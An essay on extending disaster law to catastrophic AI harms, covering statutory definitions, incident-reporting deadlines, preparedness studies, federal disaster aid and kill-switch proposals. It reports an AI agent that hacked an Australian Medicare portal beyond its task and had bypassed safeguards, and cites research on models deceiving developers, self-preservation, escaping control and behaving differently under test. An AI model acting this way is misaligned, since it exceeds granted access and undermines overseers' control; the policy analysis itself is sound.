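# Disaster law and its extension to catastrophic AI harms

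## What disaster law is and how it reached AI

Disaster law is the law that deals with catastrophic risks before, during and after the event. It covers building codes and flood defenses, the emergency authority of governors and soldiers, insurance and public money for victims, and decisions about whether to rebuild in the same place. Most of these rules are older than the field and come from land use law, insurance law, administrative law and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm). Lawyers mostly studied them separately until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. In the last few years, writers on AI policy have started to borrow from these rules to address catastrophic AI harm, meaning mass death, injury or very large economic loss caused by the development, use or malfunction of an AI system.

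### From Katrina to a textbook

Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,500 people, left hundreds of thousands homeless and did close to $100 billion in property damage. Many of the failures were legal. Farber (2012), in *Disaster law and emerging issues in Brazil*, lists them: state and federal governments had no clear division of duties, which left people on the ground unable to act; the compensation systems ran out of money; and existing social injustices got worse.

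Immediately after Hurricane Katrina, Daniel Farber, an environmental lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, and another law professor, Jim Chen, offered a course on disasters and the law. Farber recalled in a 2015 Legal Planet blog post, *Disaster Law and Policy*, that law schools had given the subject almost no attention until then, and that he and Chen felt they and their colleagues had "fallen down on the job." They published their teaching materials so that others would take up the subject. The resulting book, *Disasters and the law* (2006), was the first law school text in the area. It covers federalism, emergency response, social vulnerability, compensation, prevention and the rebuilding of New Orleans. Robert Verchick and Lisa Grow Sun joined for the second edition, which was retitled *Disaster Law and Policy* and added an international dimension. A third edition followed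 in 2015.

Disaster law grew quickly from a very small base. Farber searched a database for terms such as "levees," "oil spill" and "natural disaster" and got 23 hits in law journals for 2000–2005, then 105 for 2006–2011. Farber compares the field to environmental law around 1970, when a small group of professors and practitioners built a new subject out of scattered rules. Legal Planet's *Disaster Law* (2009) calls disaster law "the flip side of environmental law," since it deals with what nature does to people, while environmental law deals with what people do to nature. *Navigating the Intersection of Environmental Law and Disaster Law* (Farber 2011) argues that the two fields can learn from each other, because environmental lawyers know more about managing risk in advance, while disaster lawyers have thought harder about unequal exposure and about paying victims when prevention fails.

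Disaster law now has an international branch too. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly resolved to conclude a binding treaty on protecting people in disasters by the end of 2027, as O'Donnell, Switzer and colleagues report in *What Can International Disaster Law Learn from Global Health Responses?*

### A portfolio of rules

*The Role of Lawyers in a Disaster-Prone World* (Farber, 2007) gives the standard account of what makes disaster law a field rather than a set of rules that happen to matter after a flood. On this account, disaster law is about "assembling the best portfolio of legal rules to deal with ..." The word "portfolio" comes from investing, where a sensible buyer judges a holding by its effect on the whole collection. Similarly, a legal rule that looks excellent alone may do little good, or some harm, when combined with others.

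Chen (2010), in *Modern Disaster Theory*, takes the portfolio metaphor further and tries to model disaster law on the mathematics of finance. Chen acknowledges that portfolio theory relies on historical measures of risk, and that its bell-curve assumptions suit disasters badly because a few enormous events cause most of the damage. These problems weaken the mathematics more than the metaphor, since one can accept that the rules need to be judged together without believing that anyone can compute the best mix.

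The rules fall into four stages, which disaster lawyers draw as a circle.

Prevention comes first (textbooks usually call it "mitigation"). It includes land use controls, building standards, the protection of wetlands that absorb storms, and safety rules for reactors and oil rigs. Farber thinks it is the most overlooked stage and perhaps the one that could save the most lives. It is overlooked partly because rare events sound easy to ignore. If a flood comes once in a thousand years and a nuclear plant will run for fifty, the chance that the flood arrives during the plant's life is about 50 × 1/1,000, or 5 percent, which is high if the result is a meltdown. In 2011, a tsunami about 14 meters high hit the Fukushima plant, which had a seawall of about 6 meters.

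Law affects emergency response mainly through rules set before a disaster. These rules can determine who gives orders, whether the military or civilian officials take the lead, and what agencies must do to plan and train.

After a disaster, American victims can seek compensation from private insurance, lawsuits against whoever was responsible, and government programs. Each leaves large gaps. Insurers exclude catastrophic risks or leave the market after a year of heavy losses, defendants run out of assets, and public programs tend to be designed around the previous disaster.

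After a disaster, a town can rebuild as it was, rebuild to a stricter code, or move. Its choice affects the risk of the next disaster, so Farber describes rebuilding as, in a sense, the prevention stage of the next one.

Levees show why the stages need to be planned together. When a city raises its levee, floods become less frequent and the land behind it looks safe, so people build there. A flood that does come over the top then damages many more houses than it would have before. Farber gives no figures, but suppose the higher levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the number of houses behind it then triples. Even though the levee works as its engineers intended, expected yearly losses rise by half, because a flood is half as likely but does three times as much damage.

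Subsidized insurance, which pays out after a flood, draws people into dangerous areas just as levees do. A homeowner who pays the full price of flood cover learns from the premium that the site is dangerous. If the government pays part of that premium, the warning is weaker and more people move in. Economists use the term moral hazard for people taking more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Generous disaster aid can also cause it. This is not an argument against levees or insurance, because how many people move in behind a levee depends on land use policy and the terms of the insurance. A city that raises its levee and restricts building behind it may keep the full benefit.

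A levee can also move the danger somewhere else. After the floods of 1927, the United States built levees along the Mississippi. The silt that used to feed Louisiana's coastal wetlands ended up at the bottom of the Gulf of Mexico, and the wetlands sank. Every 12 kilometers of wetland lowers a storm surge by about a meter, so the levees that protected the river basin left New Orleans more exposed to a storm like Katrina.

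### What counts as a disaster

Farber objects to all three adjectives in the common view of a disaster as, in his summary, "sudden, significant, and natural."

"Natural" is the easiest term to drop. People can't control an earthquake, but they can control where they live, how well their buildings stand up and whether anyone is warned. Farber quotes with approval the geographers' saying that there is no such thing as a natural disaster. The field has always included oil spills, chemical releases and nuclear accidents, and Farber holds that the line between natural disasters and human accidents "is not fundamental." This matters for AI because a field limited to natural hazards such as hurricanes would exclude harmful computer systems.

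What counts as "significant" is partly subjective, and money depends on it, because disputes over federal relief are often about whether the event was a disaster at all.

The most fundamental objection is to the word "sudden". In December 1952 still air trapped coal smoke over London, and within four days nearly one resident in two thousand had died. Coal smoke had been a known problem in London for centuries, and a royal proclamation of 1578 had banned coal fires while Parliament was in session. Someone who treated the event as sudden and studied only those four days would miss the cause. Farber also cites a Brazilian study that attributes more than 600 deaths a year among elderly people in seven state capitals to particle pollution. People would call those deaths a disaster if they had all happened in one city in one week, but that difference doesn't matter to the victims.

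Chen prefers a test from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. A disaster on this test causes losses that "exceed the community's or society's ability to cope using its own resources." The fuller text, which Hirshon (2016) reproduces for emergency physicians, adds that disasters "can have human origins." The attraction of the test is that it is relative. The same storm may be a bad week for a rich city and a disaster for a poor one. The Red Cross also puts the idea as a fraction:

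disaster = (hazard + vulnerability) / capacity

Hazard is the physical threat, vulnerability is how exposed people are to it, and capacity is what institutions can do in response. Chen defines preparedness as the inverse of the fraction and argues that capacity is the part governments can control most. Chen admits that nobody can put real numbers into the fraction. The Red Cross wording also keeps the word "sudden," so Farber's complaint applies to it too.

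Other scholars define catastrophe differently. *Courting Disaster* (Weaver and Kysar, 2017) cites the judge Richard Posner, who reserved the word for events that threaten human survival. Weaver and Kysar themselves focus on how a catastrophe affects people's sense of right and order. Their example is Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, where a coal company's waste dam collapsed in 1972, killing 125 people and leaving more than 4,000 homeless. Survivors were housed in federal trailers, but their old communities never re-formed.

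A legislature needs something it can count. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models, supplies the most usable figure so far. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done at least one of the following:

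- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm the model did not materially contribute to. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

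The threshold of 50 people has no deep basis, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives it as 100. Buffalo Creek's death toll exceeds both figures. The statutory threshold is still a useful working measure because it is definite and is law in the state where several of the leading developers have their headquarters.

This definition differs from the disaster lawyers' definitions in three ways. First, the threshold is absolute, so an incident could qualify even if California's hospitals and budget absorbed it without strain. The Red Cross would not call that a disaster. Second, the words "single incident" bring back the suddenness that Farber distrusts, so a model that contributed to a few deaths a week in many unconnected cases might never meet the definition, however high the total. Third, the list of behaviors is narrow. If a model under human supervision accidentally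 blacked out a region's power for a week, many people might die, yet the event would seem to fall outside all three categories.

### Who makes the extension to AI

Farber does not appear to have written about AI catastrophe, and others extended disaster law to it. Lauta (2017), a disaster law scholar at Copenhagen, made an early connection in *Dysfunction and Disruption*, but only in two footnotes that refer readers to the existential risk researchers at Cambridge and to Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford.

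Jon Truby, of the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, is the writer who invokes disaster law by name. His TIME op-ed, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, announces research "based on disaster law" and calls for an international emergency plan under the United Nations. His definition of an AI emergency is close to the Red Cross test, but applied to nations instead of communities: an extraordinary event that AI causes, that risks severe harm across borders, and that is too much for any single country to cope with. It covers malfunctions, so it includes the blackout that California's list seems to miss. It also covers cases where officials only suspect that AI is involved, since proof may come late or never. However, it requires a far larger event than California's statute does. An incident that killed 51 people in Los Angeles could satisfy the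 statute but fall far short of Truby's definition.

Most of the other writers take up only one of disaster law's tools, often without mentioning the field. For the period before a disaster, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government have insurers price hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a RAND report (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), suggests disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers.

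*In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, an article in the Santa Clara High Technology Law Journal, examines one part of emergency response, the clauses in state constitutions that keep a government running after an attack. Frazier (2026) also writes about emergency response in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, but warns that fear of AI may make it normal for officials to claim emergency powers when no emergency has occurred.

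Many writers on AI have borrowed disaster law's ideas about compensation, although Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholarship on responsible AI still covers what happens after a harm much less than how to prevent one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability, which makes a developer pay whether or not it took reasonable care. Farber's own recent work on disaster liability, *Liability for Disaster Risks* (2025), recommends against strict liability. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, looks to the nuclear industry, where the law assigns liability clearly and makes insurance compulsory.

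None of these works is mainly about rebuilding. The levee example also gives a reason to be careful about borrowing one tool from disaster law without the others, because a tool's effect depends on the rules around it. Trout's proposal takes account of this. Trout expects insurers who must pay for AI disasters to model the risks and push developers toward safer designs, so that a compensation rule also helps prevent disasters, but says that such a rule cannot fully replace regulation. Whether insurers would behave that way depends on how much of the loss they bear themselves. If the government covers too much of it, AI developers, like the homeowner with subsidized flood insurance, will have less reason to reduce their risk.

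## Prevention, preparedness and resilience before and after an AI disaster

Preparedness law makes officials decide before a disaster who is in charge and who has to warn whom, because nobody has time to settle those questions during one. For example, the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Act requires local committees to identify plants that hold dangerous chemicals and the hospitals and other sites at risk nearby, write an emergency plan that names coordinators, and set a schedule for exercising it. A plant that releases a listed chemical has to notify the authorities immediately and send a written follow-up once it knows more. Most preparedness law includes some form of risk assessment, a plan, exercises and a duty to warn.

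China includes AI in its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law has four phases (prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, recovery and reconstruction). These are close to the disaster cycle, except that compensation has no phase of its own. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued guidance that applies the four phases to generative AI and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidance is not law, and China's existing AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

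For the first two phases, Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to test its models for named dangerous capabilities and to add specified safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. The tests serve as a risk assessment, and the thresholds establish in advance when the plan applies. The paper compares these policies to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes.

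The best evidence for making these policies compulsory is that some companies have not kept their voluntary commitments. Of the twenty companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, eight have not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. These cases don't show whether compulsory policies would prevent disasters, and comparing legal texts can't show that either.

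Governments need their own risk assessments and triggers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that governments should define in advance the conditions that start a crisis response. One way it proposes to do this is to add AI to the national risk register, a government's official list of threats.

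### Who has to report what

The duty to warn is the element that lawmakers have carried furthest into AI. Two American states and the European Union have set deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |
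| SB 53, where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers of frontier models | A police or public safety agency suited to the incident | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act | Signatories | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |

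Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a problem first has to decide whether it is a "critical safety incident." The statute recognizes four kinds:

- someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorization, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, in the statute's sense of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, turns into actual harm;
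- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these covers a near miss. In the other cases, the 15 days start only after a death or injury or, for the second kind, property losses above $1 billion. Zhang and colleagues describe the RAISE Act's text as nearly identical to SB 53's, so New York's shorter deadline probably applies to a similarly narrow set of events. Fines reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The EU code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which matters because a company that fears liability has a reason to stay quiet.

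### The Medicare breach

An Australian case from 2026 provides a test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model had been asked to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

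OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days after that, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government had told the public by September 24 (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

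A legal deadline could have removed part of this delay. Under both American statutes, the clock starts when the developer learns of an incident, so neither would have shortened the first 54 days. If the clock had started on August 12, a 72-hour rule would have required notice by August 15, 26 days earlier than the actual notice, cutting the gap between breach and notice from 83 days to 57. A 15-day rule would have required it by August 27, 14 days earlier, cutting the gap to 69 days.

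The statutes as written would probably have made no difference, though. Nobody died or was hurt, and nothing suggests losses near $1 billion, so the breach does not meet SB 53's first three tests. Whether it meets the fourth is arguable. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) describes the model as having bypassed safeguards during training, but that is not clearly the same as deceiving the developer, and the statute also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California, not Australia.

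A reporting duty with a wider trigger and an Australian recipient would have helped, mainly because of OpenAI's reason for waiting. The company wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI incidents. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologizes for its response as well as the breach. The chemical accident rule addresses the temptation to wait by requiring immediate notice and leaving the details for later.

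Australia may adopt something similar. In November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The reporting would include misaligned behavior and cyber incidents involving agents, so it would cover the Medicare breach. The government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The recommendations create no reporting rule and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, although the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*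 (2026) makes the duty sound settled.

Two weaknesses would remain even with a good statute. Detection was the longest part of the delay, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten it. Such a deadline may even discourage companies from searching old training runs as thoroughly as OpenAI did. The second weakness was in government, where a warning about an AI agent sat in a general inbox and then took more than a week to reach the people responsible for AI and national cybersecurity.

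### What the preparedness studies propose

Two years earlier, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had recommended a government hotline with staff who can recognize an AI emergency, which would remedy the inbox problem. Their paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how ready the US federal government was at that time. It used three scenarios: an AI system escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users defeat a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each one, they asked how the government would find out and what it could do. They noted that the National Preparedness Report, the federal government's review of its own readiness, did not mention AI risk. Their ten recommendations included formal plans with triggers, regular drills, and inspectors stationed inside AI companies, as in nuclear plants.

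The Australian breach was more mundane than any of these scenarios, but a staffed hotline and a practiced chain of command would have been useful in all four cases. The case for having them therefore doesn't depend on believing any particular scenario.

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) focus on cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. They find that governments and developers have no shared definition of such an event or agreed list of warning signs. Companies' safety frameworks also lack clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. The report recommends a common definition, escalation procedures that developers rehearse, and protected channels for employees to raise concerns. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting.

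The report's evidence is partly research that has found early signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models, and partly a set of gaps in existing arrangements. The gaps are real, and the Medicare case looks like an example, but finding that nobody has a plan is much easier than showing that a given plan would work. The report also warns that models may behave differently in tests than in use, which is a problem for any plan triggered by a test result.

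Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, asks what society would need to survive the response as well as the incident. Stopping an AI system that is out of control might require shutting down networks or power. Officials who expect that to cause mass hunger may hesitate until it is too late. Officials can order a shutdown sooner if food, medicine and electricity supplies can withstand it, so on this view resilience makes containment credible as well as limiting the damage.

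Gruetzemacher also wants a large, continuing survey in which experts list the conditions that must hold for people to be able to regain control. Recovery can then be judged by more than speed. A country recovers badly if it restores its power grid quickly but ends up with a more concentrated government or fewer options for the next incident.

The framework is conceptual and untested. It presents resilience as more politically tractable than slowing AI development, which may be true, but the paper's own example is evidence against it. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe for years, and Gruetzemacher reports that no state has acted on their findings, so resilience may get little money even if few people oppose it.

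### Rebuilding after a crisis

Disaster lawyers treat rebuilding as a way to prevent the next disaster. Australia took that approach after the Medicare breach, when it ordered government departments to urgently review the cybersecurity of their outdated systems.

For larger shocks, Chatham House examines what governments built after three crises in other fields. The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value and hit all the major economies at once. Governments replaced a loose forum of regulators with the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, known as Basel III. Regulators also began scoring the largest banks by their importance to the financial system. A bank whose score passes a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, so regulators don't have to argue for these measures during a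 crisis.

In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Some trusts shut down their own systems because they had received no central advice in time. The crisis was avoidable because the attackers had used a known software flaw. In response, Britain centralized its handling of cyber crises, but very little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction.

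COVID-19 was far worse than either, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths and an estimated 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths, but it produced few lasting international mechanisms. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, governments argued about where the virus came from, and the Pandemic Agreement that eventually followed makes some important commitments non-binding and omits others.

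Chatham House concludes that lasting reform is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers alike, has a clear cause, falls in a field with respected experts, and finds working institutions already in place. This is plausible, but three cases are too few to separate the effects of these four conditions from one another, let alone from the other differences between crises such as a bank run and a virus. The study also looks at whether new rules followed a crisis, which is a weaker test than whether the next crisis did less harm. Chatham House concedes that the success of the financial response is still disputed.

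If the conditions are roughly correct, an AI disaster would be unlikely to lead to international reform. Investigators might trace it to one company in one country, which could provoke the kind of blame that damaged cooperation over COVID-19. National reforms like those that followed WannaCry seem more likely, and Australia has begun such reforms.

Governments can still improve their chances by drafting the rules early. Chatham House gives the example of a US-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used as coolants. The text was ready years before politics allowed governments to adopt it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A draft AI treaty could likewise be ready for governments to adopt after a disaster, provided that the disaster resembles the one its drafters had in mind.

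### Planning without a loss record

One objection to AI preparedness is that it copies the procedures of disaster planning without the data that make them rational. Flood planners use decades of river levels and damage claims to estimate how often the water will reach a given height, and they can then compare the cost of a higher levee with the losses it would prevent. AI has no such record, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe.

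The usual argument for preparing for AI disasters is that governments already plan for events they can't quantify. Wasil and colleagues cite terrorism and pandemics, and argue that a threat only has to be plausible to justify a plan. The think tank CNAS (2025) similarly concludes from the uncertainty about AI scenarios that policymakers need awareness and a fast response more than a precise forecast. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council during a "robot insurgency". Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises that replay past incidents and near misses.

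Expert judgment is another substitute. In a RAND study, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 experts about 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds, and the experts had limited optimism about how feasible the measures were. This method can show where experts agree, but there are no past AI catastrophes against which to check whether they are right.

The reply holds well for cheap, general measures such as a staffed hotline, a reporting deadline or an annual drill, because scenarios are good at showing when these are missing. It is much weaker for expensive measures, where officials must decide how much to spend. A scenario can show that a long power cut would be terrible, but not whether to expect one in ten years or in ten thousand. The same problem affects Gruetzemacher's proposal that officials should shut down infrastructure only when the damage from an incident roughly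 equals the damage the shutdown would cause. Officials would have to estimate both quickly, with no earlier case to guide them.

Near misses supply some of the missing numbers, but fewer than one might hope. Suppose developers report 1,000 cases in which an agent breaks into a system, and none ends in catastrophe. By a standard statistical rule, the chance of catastrophe per case is probably below 3 in 1,000. At that limit, 10,000 cases the following year could still produce 30 catastrophes. The calculation also assumes that next year's agents resemble this year's, but developers replace their models every few months. Climate change also makes flood records a less reliable guide to future floods, though the problem there is milder.

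Even this much requires developers to report near misses, most of which SB 53 does not cover. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, which could become the start of a loss record. Under the current definition of a critical safety incident, the summary would omit a case like the Medicare breach.

Many of the expensive measures are better justified by their usefulness in other disasters. Food reserves and backup power also help after an earthquake, a cyberattack by people or a severe solar storm, and some of those hazards have historical records. A government can justify much of the spending on those grounds and treat protection against an AI disaster as an additional benefit. The case for measures with no other use, such as inspectors inside AI companies, has to rest on scenarios and whatever near misses come to light.

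## Emergency powers when an AI disaster strikes

When a disaster overwhelms an American state, its governor can ask the President for help under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster statute. The Act lets federal agencies pay for emergency work, send supplies and staff, and help households. Victims of an AI disaster could get some of this aid, but the Act does not authorize the government to make an AI developer shut down a model. Proposals in the United States and Britain would create that power.

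### Who asks and who declares

Disaster response in the United States starts locally and moves up a level only when the level below runs out of resources. A mayor turns to neighboring towns and then to the state. The governor can call out the National Guard and borrow crews from other states under a compact that all fifty have joined. If that isn't enough, the governor asks the President for a declaration, and the President decides after the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews the request. Federal aid is never automatic and only supplements what the states do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023).

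The President can declare either an emergency or a major disaster. An emergency is "any occasion or instance" in which the President decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. A major disaster is a much narrower category, limited to a "natural catastrophe" or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion," that the President finds has caused damage severe enough to justify the aid.

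The definition of a major disaster used to be broader. The 1974 version of the Act ended its list of hazards with "other catastrophe," words that would easily cover an AI disaster. The definition of an emergency ended the same way, and President Carter declared emergencies for Love Canal, a New York neighborhood built on a chemical dump, and for the arrival of Cuban refugees in Florida in 1980. Both decisions were controversial. In 1988 Congress limited major disasters to the present list but broadened the definition of an emergency.

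A major disaster declaration can unlock considerably more aid.

| Kind of aid | Emergency | Major disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Paying governments and some nonprofits for emergency work | Yes | Yes |
| Repairing or replacing public facilities and equipment | No | Yes |
| Help for households with housing, medical and funeral costs | Yes | Yes |
| Crisis counseling | Yes | Yes |
| Unemployment assistance, legal services and food aid | No | Yes |
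| Grants to reduce the damage from future disasters | No | Yes |
| Loans from the Small Business Administration | Usually only for private nonprofits | Households, businesses and nonprofits |

### An AI failure in three states

Suppose an AI agent disables card payments and hospital records across Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky for two weeks, without causing a fire or explosion. Some patients die because doctors can't check their medication, and shops close because few customers carry cash.

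A request for a major disaster declaration would probably fail. A major disaster must be a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion, and a software failure is none of these. FEMA also bases its recommendation mainly on the damage to public infrastructure relative to the state's population, and here the buildings are intact. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2023) finds the same two problems with mass shootings and gas attacks, which can kill many people without a fire or an explosion.

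An emergency declaration fits because the states need help to save lives. Normally each of the three governors would have to ask for one. The President can act without a request if the federal government has primary responsibility for the response, as it did after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. This exception looks plausible if terrorists or a foreign government directed the agent, but less so if a private company's product malfunctioned.

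FEMA could then pay state and local governments and eligible nonprofit hospitals for emergency measures such as temporary clinics. Families could get help with medical bills and funerals. But the declaration would not cover replacing the hospitals' record systems. Employees of the closed shops would get no disaster unemployment assistance, and their employers could not normally get disaster loans. The three states would also not receive the grants for reducing future damage, which are the Act's main link between recovery and prevention.

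Even this limited aid is at the President's discretion. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the first President Bush refused the state's request for an emergency declaration. FEMA also turned down Florida's request after the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando.

If the agent had instead caused a gas explosion that destroyed a hospital, a major disaster declaration would be possible, because the Act covers explosions regardless of cause. But the President can still refuse to issue one, as President Clinton did when New York requested a declaration after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people on board.

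COVID-19 provides the best argument that the definition could cover the software failure. The Act's list of natural catastrophes does not mention disease, and the virus damaged no roads or buildings, yet all fifty states received major disaster declarations in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) attributes these declarations to a broad reading of "any natural catastrophe." The list follows the word "including," so other natural events can qualify. The lack of physical damage might therefore not matter if a President wanted to help the three states. The word "natural" is a bigger obstacle, because a pandemic at least resembles the other hazards on the list, while a failure in software that a company built and sold does not.

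As a result, an outbreak of a virus that someone designed with an AI model might well qualify as a major disaster, especially if nobody knew in the first weeks where the virus had come from, but the payments failure would not qualify even if it did more harm.

FEMA can also coordinate a response without a declaration. In the late 1990s, officials feared that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail in many places at once. FEMA led the federal working group on emergency services, wrote a special supplement to the national response plan and helped states prepare. This is probably the closest precedent for a widespread AI failure, but officials knew the date and had almost two years to get ready.

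Congress could close much of the gap by amending the Act. It could widen the definition of a major disaster, have FEMA consider more than damage to infrastructure, or offer more kinds of aid after an emergency declaration. The Congressional Research Service lists these options for terrorism, but they would work for AI too. Opponents say that states and insurers should pay when physical damage is small. That argument is weaker for an AI failure, which could cause enormous economic losses without damaging a building.

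### Orders to AI developers

None of this aid would stop the agent. Other federal statutes give the President some authority over private companies, but no federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends starting the response before anyone gets hurt. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case" that sets out claims about the model's safety. Any later event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours so that a government agency could coordinate containment. Unless the agency could also give orders, containment would still depend on the developer's cooperation.

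Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, would let the government block a model, but only with a court order.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, proposed giving British ministers the power, in a crisis, to demand information from AI companies, direct what the companies do and restrict access to their models. Gevao notes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre based its framework on Britain's approach to biological security. The Centre's report contains 34 proposals. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, told TIME that officials relying on old statutes may pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything." He offers these powers as an alternative to regulating the models themselves, on the assumption that companies will deploy dangerous models more widely than anyone would like.

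Members of both houses of Parliament have since tried to add a "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The MPs' version would let the government close data centers if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones called a similar power a "vital safety net". *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) adds that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology.

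The British government's position has shifted. On September 4, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems. A week later, the Cabinet Office opposed the kill switch, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). It said that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

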